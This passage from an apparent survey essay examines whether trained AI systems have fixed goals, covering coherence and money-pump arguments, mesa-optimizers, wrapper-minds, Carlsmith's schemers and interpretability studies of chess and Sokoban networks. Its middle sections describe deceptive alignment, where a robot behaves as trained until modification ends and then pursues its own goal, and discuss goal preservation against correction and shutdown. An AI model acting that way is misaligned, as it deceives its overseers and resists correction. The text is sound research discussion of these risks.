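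Yudkowsky extends the argument from rankings to amounts. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No consistent exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded one orange for 2 apples and another for 3.

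Another of his examples concerns gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person gets nothing if a coin lands heads and gets one of the first two options if it lands tails. A switch determines which one, and it starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she is choosing between the first two options, so she pays another penny to move it back.

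Yudkowsky does not claim that an agent contains the prices or utilities that fit its choices. He concedes in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. For gambles, he has in mind Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion rules out no behaviour. Shah and later writers point out that one can always write a utility function over whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that happens. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises expected utility if it is scored like the bottle cap, with 1 for what it does and 0 for anything else.

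The philosopher Adam Bales makes the same point about money pumps in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). In his example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences look circular, but it may value a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If having the valued item at each moment is worth 1, having either of the others is worth 0, and a penny is worth 0.1, then trading all the way round is worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, while keeping the apple is worth 1. Katja Grace, retelling Shah's objection, compares this to a traveller who pays an airline for a trip to Paris and back and isn't worried that she ends up where she started with less money.

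In all these examples, the mushroom slice at the end counts as a different outcome from the one at the beginning. If an agent may care about its whole history, no money pump can prove it inconsistent, and the claim that it maximises expected utility predicts nothing. The claim makes predictions only if there are limits on what the agent can care about.

Yudkowsky's hospital example shows a limit of the coherence argument. An administrator called Robert has $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, or dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and save three lives apiece. If he buys the transplant instead of ten machines, he saves 29 fewer people for the same money. Setting aside purchases too large for his remaining budget, either his choices fit some fixed price per life or he could have saved more people.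 An auditor could test this from his accounts. But Yudkowsky had to assume that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible. Bales concludes that, in general, the argument needs substantive knowledge of what an AI will want, although part of its appeal was that it seemed to need very little.

Some replies accept Shah's logic but dispute how much it matters. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that the argument is technically sound, but adds that a system will look goal-directed whenever it is useful to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. This is close to Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, since a function written to match a past record doesn't predict the next action. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the pressure towards coherence is still real. A defender can also find the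 missing limit in the way people build AI, because developers who grade a system on its results will tend to train out behaviour that spends money to end up back where it started. That may well be right, but this defence relies on a prediction about developers.

### Two options with neither preferred

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the cited theorems do not establish the claim even for agents that care only about outcomes. The representation theorems link axioms to a utility function but do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict only beliefs. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. A bet that pays 0.8 apples either way then looks worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so this person swaps a whole apple for it and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. The complete class theorem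 concerns beliefs and choices, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which is easy to mistake for indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg.

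The standard money pump against preference gaps starts with a person who holds the egg. She may swap it for the album, since she does not prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg less a dollar, since she does not prefer the album to that either. She has then lost a dollar, but her preferences did not compel her to make either trade. Thornley proposes that such agents follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg less a dollar and keeps the album. He argues that this policy blocks every pump of this kind and never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards from them.

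The proviso about transitivity may be hard to meet. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with preference gaps will violate transitivity if it forbids them to prefer one option to another that never does worse. Doody also assumes that gaps expose an agent to money pumps. Bales suspects that the money pump against gaps succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether an AI will decide by maximising expected utility. The policy does, oddly, make choices depend on history. Someone who started with the album and never held the egg may accept the egg minus a dollar, but someone who gave up the egg must refuse it. No single ranking of the objects fits both choices.

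Yudkowsky's fruit trades suggest a reason for an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences even if nobody can use it as a money pump. Suppose a delivery robot serves an east office and a west office and has no view on how to trade deliveries to one against deliveries to the other. It prefers one plan to another only if the first gives neither office fewer expected deliveries and at least one office more. A coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets. On heads, it can make three more deliveries to the east office and one fewer to the west. On tails, it can make three more to the west and one fewer to the east.

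| Plan | Expected change, east | Expected change, west | Exchange rate that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Accept only on heads | +1.5 | −0.5 | An east delivery is worth more than three west ones |
| Accept only on tails | −0.5 | +1.5 | A west delivery is worth more than three east ones |
| Accept both offers | +1 | +1 | Anything between these |

A robot that turns down every trade it does not strictly prefer will refuse both offers, though planning to accept both would have been better for both offices. Refusing does not cause a sure loss, because however the coin lands, the result is not worse by the robot's own ranking. Thornley's policy therefore allows the refusal, but a robot that compares whole plans in advance will avoid it. That robot's choices will then fit some exchange rate, though the argument does not determine which one. Its plan for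 tomorrow could also fit a different rate from its plan for next week, unless it plans for both together.

Designers may have a reason to leave some gaps in an agent's preferences. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a commentary on a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, mentions that some partial solutions to the problem of shutting down an AI rely on incomplete preferences. If a machine's preferences have a gap between stopping at noon and stopping at midnight, a small advantage to either option may not make the machine prefer it, so the machine may have no reason to spend even a penny on influencing when people switch it off. The commentary and Thornley both note that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. If they are right, an agent with gaps escapes those pumps too.

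### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

Bales doubts that a capable system would remove every inconsistency. Violating the continuity axiom, for example, doesn't expose an agent to a money pump that guarantees a loss. An AI that treats some catastrophe as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, or even a 0.001% risk. That may be unwise, but each penny lowers the risk, so the AI never pays for nothing.

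Where money pumps do exist, Bales weighs the benefit of immunity against the drawbacks of achieving it. An inconsistency does no harm until somebody finds it and has the means to exploit it, and most real exploitation relies on other methods, such as fraud, threats or better information. Effort spent making preferences consistent could instead improve the system's financial reasoning. Calculating expected utility exactly is also intractable for a detailed model of the world. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could even lose by building a consistent successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A, while the original AI would rather have C and keep the money.

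Bales also cites company boards, which face fierce competition but often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, although each member's preferences are consistent. Bales calls this evidence suggestive at most, and boards differ from AI systems in many ways. He concludes that competitive pressure will push AI towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, mainly in situations it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it.

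### Consistent today, different tomorrow

Even if all these objections failed, the axioms would still let an agent's ranking change from one day to the next. The pizza pump assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same. If she had changed her mind between offers, each swap would have given her what she wanted at that moment.

A money pump that exploits changes in preference has to work across time. Suppose an office worker has ordered coffee beans for Friday. On Monday she prefers tea and pays a penny to change the order. On Tuesday she prefers coffee again and pays a penny to change it back. On Friday she gets the coffee but is two pennies poorer, which is worse by both Monday's and Tuesday's preferences than getting the coffee without paying for the changes.

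| Situation on Monday | Monday | Tuesday | Result on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not foresee the change | Pays a penny for tea | Pays a penny for coffee | Coffee, two pennies poorer |
| She foresees it | Leaves the order alone | Leaves the order alone | Coffee, no loss |
| She foresees it and can lock the order | Pays for tea and a lock | Cannot change the order | Tea, less the price of the switch and the lock |

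The loss in the top row happens only if both rankings are about the same delivery. If she had drunk tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, she would have got what she paid for each time. Her preference must also change back, so she would keep losing money only if she kept wavering while a trader waited. The loss also depends on her not looking ahead. In the middle row she avoids every sure loss, even though her preferences still change.

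She acts to keep Monday's ranking in control only in the bottom row. If tea is worth ten pennies more to her than coffee on Monday, she would pay up to nine for the lock after spending one on the switch. She would pay this because she judges Tuesday's choice by Monday's preferences, which is the premise of the goal-preservation argument. The money pump does not establish that premise, so Omohundro's step from having a utility function to protecting it needs other support.

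Formal versions of the coherence argument can assume fixed preferences in their set-up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a Markov decision process in which every action has one known result, and assigns values only to the state at a single final time. This answers Shah's objection, because two histories that end in the same state get the same value. But since only the final state has a value, the set-up cannot represent an agent whose ranking of final states changes over time.

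One could instead add dates to the outcomes, as Bales did with the fruit, and say that the office worker has always wanted Friday's order to be tea on Monday and to change to coffee on Tuesday. Her utility function is then fixed, like the delivery robot's reward once the state includes the user's order. This function gives her no reason to resist the change on Tuesday, because she has wanted that change all along.

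Bales's other example of a successful but exploitable institution is a democracy. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, and each reversal costs money. He suggests that countries put up with this because the costs are low or the system's benefits outweigh them. A robot's owner may likewise put up with some wasted trips in return for the robot accepting every new order.

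## Applying the picture to trained neural networks

Coherence arguments concern the pattern of an agent's choices, but a neural network also has internal structure that nobody designed. The classical picture would fit a network best if training had produced a goal, a world model and a search process inside it. Hubinger and colleagues, who coined the term mesa-optimizer, give reasons to expect training to produce at least the goal and the search process.

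### A definition that fits a chess program

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Shannon's chess program fits every part of this definition. AlphaZero, whose network learned most of the scoring, also fits.

| Requirement | Shannon's program | AlphaZero | A network that plays without an added search |
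|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Legal moves, from written rules | Legal moves, from written rules | Whatever training produces |
| Search | Minimax, which a programmer writes | Tree search, which programmers wrote | Only if training produces one |
| Objective | f(P) | Results of finished games and learned values | Only if training produces one |

A system in the last column would be a mesa-optimizer if training had supplied the entry in every row. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a plain network could play chess well only by learning something like a tree search.

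The definition requires less than the classical picture, because it does not mention a world model. A program that drafts a hundred sentences and prints the shortest is an optimizer, although it has no world model. The definition also allows the objective to change, as it did in Samuel's checkers program.

"Goal" can mean three different things for a trained system. The *base objective* is the score that guides training, and it is the only one of the three that engineers choose. The *mesa-objective* is the one the network's internal search uses, if the network does any such search. The *behavioural objective* is the one an observer would infer from watching the system. An observer could infer one even for a bottle cap, which keeps liquid in a bottle without doing any search.

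### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory, because they thought that mesa-optimizers would mostly appear in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their first reason is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that contributes x bits of its own in every situation, and the rest on tuning the network's habits. If there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to stretch across all of them, so each situation receives

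(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². At x = 10, training has spent everything on the internal search.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with that x | Bits per situation with no internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The result depends on the situations having nothing in common. If 1,000 situations fall into 20 kinds, and one policy works for every situation of the same kind, then N is really 20 and an internal search adds half a bit. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that its count of situations is vague. They also note that developers used far more computation to train networks than to run them, which favours habits. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to search, and language models now store such results when they write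 out their working before answering.

Their second reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search can be a short way of writing down a complicated one. The delivery robot's building had five places, so a table of 40 entries could replace the route finder. In a building with 1,000 rooms, a table with one entry for each pair of room and destination would need 999,000 entries, even if no door were ever locked. A map in which each room has three doors needs only 1,500 links, and the route finder stays the same length. But a short program can take a long time to run, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do only limited computation for each output. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect pressure towards short descriptions to favour search, and pressure towards speed to favour habits worked out beforehand in training. Both pressures can act on the same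 network.

The third reason is that people plan, so a system that predicts people has to reason about planning, and it could use the same machinery to make its own plans. This is plausible for networks that learn from human writing. But such a network has to model many writers with incompatible aims, and each writer's aim is a fact to predict. In the delivery robot example, those aims would be part of the map, and this argument gives no reason for any one of them to become the destination.

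Gradient descent may also fail to find a useful search procedure, because it improves a network by small steps and half a search procedure may be no more useful than none. Evolution overcame this obstacle, at least in animals that plan, and Hubinger and colleagues use it as their main analogy. It selected for the spread of genes and produced people, who search for ways to get food, company and many other things but seldom care how common their genes are.

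These reasons all concern search. None of them favours a single goal that never changes, and the first may favour goals that do change. If training sends the robot to a different room each time, a network that searches for a route to whichever room the current order names will score better than one that always heads for the office.

### A goal that outlasts training

The separate, stable goal appears in what Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. In their example, a robot starts in one corner of a small grid. Its training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and the engineers can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on a training trip, the engineers' algorithm replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B on the remaining trips,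 it reaches B three times. A robot that knows all this will therefore go to A until training is over.

For this to happen, the robot must have an objective that extends beyond its next modification, know roughly what training rewards, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage an objective that extends that far.

The information that training rewards A could enter the robot's objective, so that it wants to reach A, or its knowledge of the world, so that it knows others want A but can go on wanting B. Once the robot behaves perfectly because it knows what others want, its reward no longer depends on what it wants itself, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that its objective may then "crystallize".

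This is the classical separation of goal from world model, now inside a trained network. The example also assumes that modification replaces B with A and leaves the robot's knowledge and planning unchanged. A designer could guarantee both features in STRIPS by keeping the goal formula separate from the operators, but in a network, training would have to produce them.

### The outermost loop

Many discussions of advanced AI assume more than a separate goal. Critics call the full arrangement the *wrapper structure*, and it combines several assumptions:

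- The system has one terminal goal.
- Nothing in the system's own running changes that goal.
- The outermost process in the system chooses whatever best serves the goal, or the system behaves as though it did.
- That process decides which of the system's abilities to use and when, and no ability can alter the goal in return.

Suppose that a machine of this kind, whose only goal is to make paperclips, also plays chess superbly. Its skill comes from a routine that searches for good moves, not from its goal, and the routine would work just as well with another goal. Critics extend the point to general abilities such as planning, proving theorems and working out what someone else is thinking. If those abilities account for the machine's competence, it is unclear what an unchanging goal would add to it.

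Humans are the critics' main evidence. People became more capable than the other apes without having a fixed goal, and their aims change over a lifetime, often with their approval. Evolution therefore supports only half of the argument that uses it. It shows that a selection process can produce planners that don't want what the process selected for, but the planners it produced do not have fixed goals. Omohundro's argument about goal preservation doesn't support the other half either, because it assumes an agent that already has a fixed goal.

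The difference matters for safety because a machine with the wrapper structure could fully understand an objection to its goal and still have no reason to act on it, whereas a machine without the structure might revise its goal in response.

Many defenders of the picture expect a fixed goal to form after training, as a system with unstable goals acts to make them stable, so they need not claim that training installs one. Suppose that on odd days a robot wants a trolley to be in the office, on even days it wants the trolley in the kitchen, and each preference covers every day, including the days when the robot acts on the other. Each preference gains 1 point for a day with the trolley in its preferred room, and every move subtracts 0.6 from both. If the robot moves the trolley every morning for 14 days, each preference scores 7 − 14 × 0.6 = −1.4. If it moves the trolley once a week, each scores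 7 − 2 × 0.6 = 5.8. Both preferences are therefore better satisfied by a binding agreement to move it weekly. The office preference would score higher still, at 13.4, if the robot locked the trolley in the office after a single move. In either case, the robot stops switching between goals.

The argument works for a robot that can foresee its own changes and bind its later self. People can do both to some extent, but they bind themselves in only a few matters, such as pensions, and leave most of their aims open. This suggests that the pressure to keep goals stable may be weak even in capable planners. A machine that can edit its own program could bind itself more easily than a person can, though, so people are only a partial guide.

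Another reply is that a machine whose goals keep shifting will still seek resources and try to stay in operation, since both help with almost any goal. That seems right, so lacking a wrapper does not make a machine safe. But such a machine has less reason to protect any particular goal, and protecting a goal is what would stop an owner from correcting a mistake.

Some defenders go further and expect machines without this structure to build successors that have it, because they think nothing else pursues a goal as efficiently. But a machine would have to be very sure of its current goals before making them permanent in a successor.

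People also disagree about whether training itself pushes a network towards a single goal. The argument that it does is that gradient descent should weaken or redirect habits that earn less reward, until everything in the network serves the reward. A critic of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a post on this question, objects that the post does not try to show that a single-goal structure is natural for intelligence in general. The critic adds that training which selects for reward throughout could still produce a competent, goal-directed agent that does not pursue reward.

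A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the second objection. In training, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights the lamp, and the reward depends on the light. A network that seeks light and a network that seeks button presses behave identically, so the reward produces no gradient that would turn one into the other.

### Clean and messy goals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, a system that earns high reward in training to gain power later. The robot that visits corner A for the sake of corner B is an example. Carlsmith observes that people discussing schemers often picture a model with a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", in which gradient descent can replace the goal in the slot and the engine will immediately pursue the new one. He calls this *clean* goal-directedness. In the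 *messy* kind, behaviour comes from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which of them are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

Carlsmith places people somewhere between the two. Someone can reason her way through a task she has never seen before, which looks like an engine with a replaceable goal. The same person may find herself reaching for a cookie she hadn't wanted until she walked past the jar. Habits can also beat explicit reasoning, as the quick lookup did in Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than one who reasons out every trade, although those instincts would work badly in a different market. Carlsmith thinks even somewhat superhuman systems will probably keep some of this messiness, because they too will have limited computing power and experience.

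If goals are messy, changing one may take more than a small edit. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and doubts that any tiny adjustment to the connections in the man's brain would make him care mainly about the distant future. Gradient descent makes only tiny adjustments, each of which must improve the score. Still, Carlsmith does not rule out that gradient descent could turn an ordinary model into a schemer, since networks with very many parameters can change in ways that are hard to foresee.

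Messiness also casts doubt on the idea that a schemer would perform as well as a system that cares about its task. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm: Fred, who loves the work, and Bob, an animal-rights advocate who wants the wages to give to animal charities. Bob would probably be worse at the job however hard he tried, because his compassion would slow him down and distract him. Some people, such as spies, perform well for purely instrumental reasons, so the example shows only that equal performance is not guaranteed.

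Messy systems could still be dangerous, since people are messy and some of them seek power. A messy system might also develop more coherent goals by reflecting on the ones it has. Carlsmith describes a model that begins with vague inclinations towards collecting gold coins, reflects on them, and concludes that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. He notes that many people never reflect on their aims this systematically and still do difficult work, and that those who do reflect this way often settle on short-term goals. His report assumes that advanced models will be goal-directed, but he says that relying too much on the expected-utility maximiser is one of the most likely ways in which thinking about AI alignment has gone wrong.

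### Whether there is a goal to find

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to the idea of a goal slot. They contrast *goal realism*, the view that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour and explains it, with *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. They defend reductionism, arguing that a trained system learns many habits that different contexts activate, and that people may or may not choose to sum these up as a goal. They count Dennett among the philosophers with similar views.

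The distinction bears on an argument that training should, other things equal, produce a schemer, because very many goals would give a system a reason to scheme and comparatively few would make it behave well for its own reasons. Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers with up to four digits. A network that learns to add 992 of those pairs correctly could give any answer for the other 99,999,008, and almost every possible set of those answers is wrong. By this reasoning, networks should fail on new sums, but trained networks generally succeed on them.

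Someone could accept this point about behaviour and still count goals if goals are the underlying cause of behaviour, which is why realism about goals matters. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves attention unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope think this version makes the same mistake. The arithmetic shows that a count of possibilities is a poor guide to what training selects, but we would need evidence about the biases of gradient descent to conclude that training selects against schemers.

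They also argue that goal slots hurt performance and use extra capacity. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules, and a system with a fully replaceable goal must keep information that only some other goal would need. Grimm and colleagues' value-equivalent models save capacity by leaving such information out. But separable parts could still form inside a network trained as a whole. And when the training tasks vary widely, the flexibility to pursue different goals helps the network score well.

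Belrose and Pope consider a hospital planning system with an explicit objective. It asks a language model for N possible operation plans, uses a trained classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system exactly meets the definition of an optimizer. They argue that raising N would make it find plans with oddly low estimates, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, and that it would not make the system scheme to avoid lawsuits, for example by blackmailing the administrators.

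The case is strong evidence against the idea that a system with an internal objective will pursue it coherently in the world, which Hubinger and colleagues had marked as an assumption. It is less reassuring, since patients who need surgery also do badly under the endless cleaning. The result also depends on the language model's habits, which determine what plans are available to choose from. A planner that composed its own plans step by step and predicted their effects, as STRIPS does, would not be limited in this way.

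Much of the practical disagreement remains whichever view of goals is right. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Engineers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. A realist would ask whether its goal was doors or redness, while a reductionist would ask which of its habits will guide it in the new maze. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns take over in unfamiliar situations. Both sides would have to test the network or examine its workings to answer their question.

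### Services with an end

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that studies of superintelligence usually cast AI as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He suggests starting instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from the tasks those systems perform. On this approach, according to the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, agents are one class of product among many, and a highly capable collection of services does not need to be an agent.

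A service, such as a program that translates a document or checks a proof, works within some allowance of time and computing power and then stops. As with STRIPS, Bostrom's argument about resources does not apply once the task is done. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend narrow tasks, but their reason is that a network gains less from learning to search when its training is less varied.

People may want AIs to do more than bounded jobs, however. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over the next year. The company can't train the system by running many year-long trials, so it might reward short-term steps that look likely to raise that profit, or connect trained models into an agent that nobody has trained directly on the year's profit. Even safety training can concern long-term outcomes, since a developer who teaches a model not to help with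 bombs wants it to refuse when the bomb would go off in ten years' time. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that models with short-term goals could do much of the research on making AI safe, such as looking for bugs in code or running brief experiments.

Developers now often use one general-purpose network for many bounded jobs. Neither Drexler's services nor the single-minded agent quite describes this arrangement. The current debate is partly about how long such a system's goals would last. Some forecasters expect AI systems to be capable enough within a few years to lock in whatever values they then have. Sceptics reply that many companies are building different systems and keep retraining them on new data, which changes their goals along with their abilities.

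A developer can also repeatedly remind an agent of its user's current instructions as it works. The user can then edit those instructions, but what the agent does with them still depends on its training. During a long task, it might conclude that its real goal is something else.

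## What experiments find inside trained systems

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well on its own. Researchers have since examined networks that play without an added search, mostly on board games and grid puzzles, where anyone can check whether a move is right. Other experiments test whether a trained system has a world model, whether it has a goal that someone could find and replace, and whether its choices are consistent.

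### Chess without an outer search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how well a network can play chess when no program looks ahead for it. They took 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, a short program has the network score each legal move and picks the move with the highest score, without generating the opponent's replies.

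The network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions that programs play on, because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because people and programs seldom play each other, which may skew the ratings. They also ran a tournament among programs, including Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design.

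| Program | Search outside the network | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None, apart from comparing the legal moves | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
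| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100% |

An outer search still adds a great deal of playing strength. The 566-point gap between the two versions of Leela means that the one with search would take about 96% of the points in a match between them. The leading engines still search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) rates Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 on a different scale.

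The weaknesses of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network resemble those of Samuel's checkers program, which could not finish a won game with two kings against one. The network gives about the same top score to a move that leads to mate in three and one that leads to mate in five. It keeps no record of which mate its earlier moves were leading to, so it can switch between mates and sometimes fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves once all of them looked certain to win.

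Memorised positions cannot explain the results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But researchers cannot tell from playing strength whether the network looks ahead internally or applies many learned patterns, so they have to examine its computation.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network looks ahead. The network keeps a separate array of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the arrays through 15 layers. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. The network receives only the starting position. If it plays the knight move because of the mate that follows, the numbers for h4 should affect that choice.

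The team ran the network a second time on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added or removed. They copied the numbers for a single square and layer from that run into the run on the real puzzle. When they copied the square where the third move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell, on average, by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 squares that played no special part in the puzzle was, on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

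Two further tests supported this. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that link to zero lowered the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. The team also trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

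Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles that would favour look-ahead. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. They also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which a search has to do.

Later work has found signs of such comparison. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and represents more than one sequence, though this varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network and found separate, parallel chains of computation for different candidate moves. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking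 a pawn with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues trace this to features that give too much weight to one defensive consideration.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They converted the numbers after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. Using nearly the same selection rules as before, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

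The look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move matters as it does in solved puzzles, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the late layers increasingly favour safe moves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the output of a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less. The edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. They ran these tests on only one network, and they used hand-written scoring terms from an old version of Stockfish as stand-ins for what the network computes.

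The training objective does not explain the mistakes, because Leela's policy learns to match the results of a tree search that puts an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues think caution serves the network well in its training games and carries over to rare positions where caution is wrong.

Leela's network also has an output that estimates who will win. Given the position after the correct move and the position after the move the network chose, this output rates the correct one higher in 97% of forgotten puzzles. An optimizer that always chose the option scoring highest on its internal objective would have played the correct move. In Leela, a learned bias toward caution in the late layers takes the place of the wrapper's outermost process and determines whether the result of the look-ahead reaches the output. An engineer who assumed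 that the look-ahead controlled the network's play would predict the wrong move in thousands of positions.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban well. The network carries an internal state from one move to the next and runs through its three layers three times before each move. Unlike MuZero, it has no component built to predict the next position and no separate search program.

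The team trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, these directions look like arrows leading from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, the arrows extend forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, along several routes at a time, and the network changes a route that turns out to be blocked. The plans improve if the player has to stand still for five steps at the start.

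To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally takes. They then edited the network's internal state to erase the short route and mark the start of the long one. Depending on the layer and the type of level, the network completed the level by the long route 56% to 99% of the time, compared with 4% to 34% when the edits used random probes.

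Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had distinguished more strictly between having a plan and searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted results and selecting the plan with the highest value. In the network they found a plan that predicts over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. They also found that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces the reward. When they forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that circling gives the network more time to compute. But they found no stored value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in their sense.

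A year later the group studied the network's weights directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They identified 59 *channels*, each a grid of numbers covering the board, that hold the plan. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means the player will push a box right from that square. Clearing the stored contents of these channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

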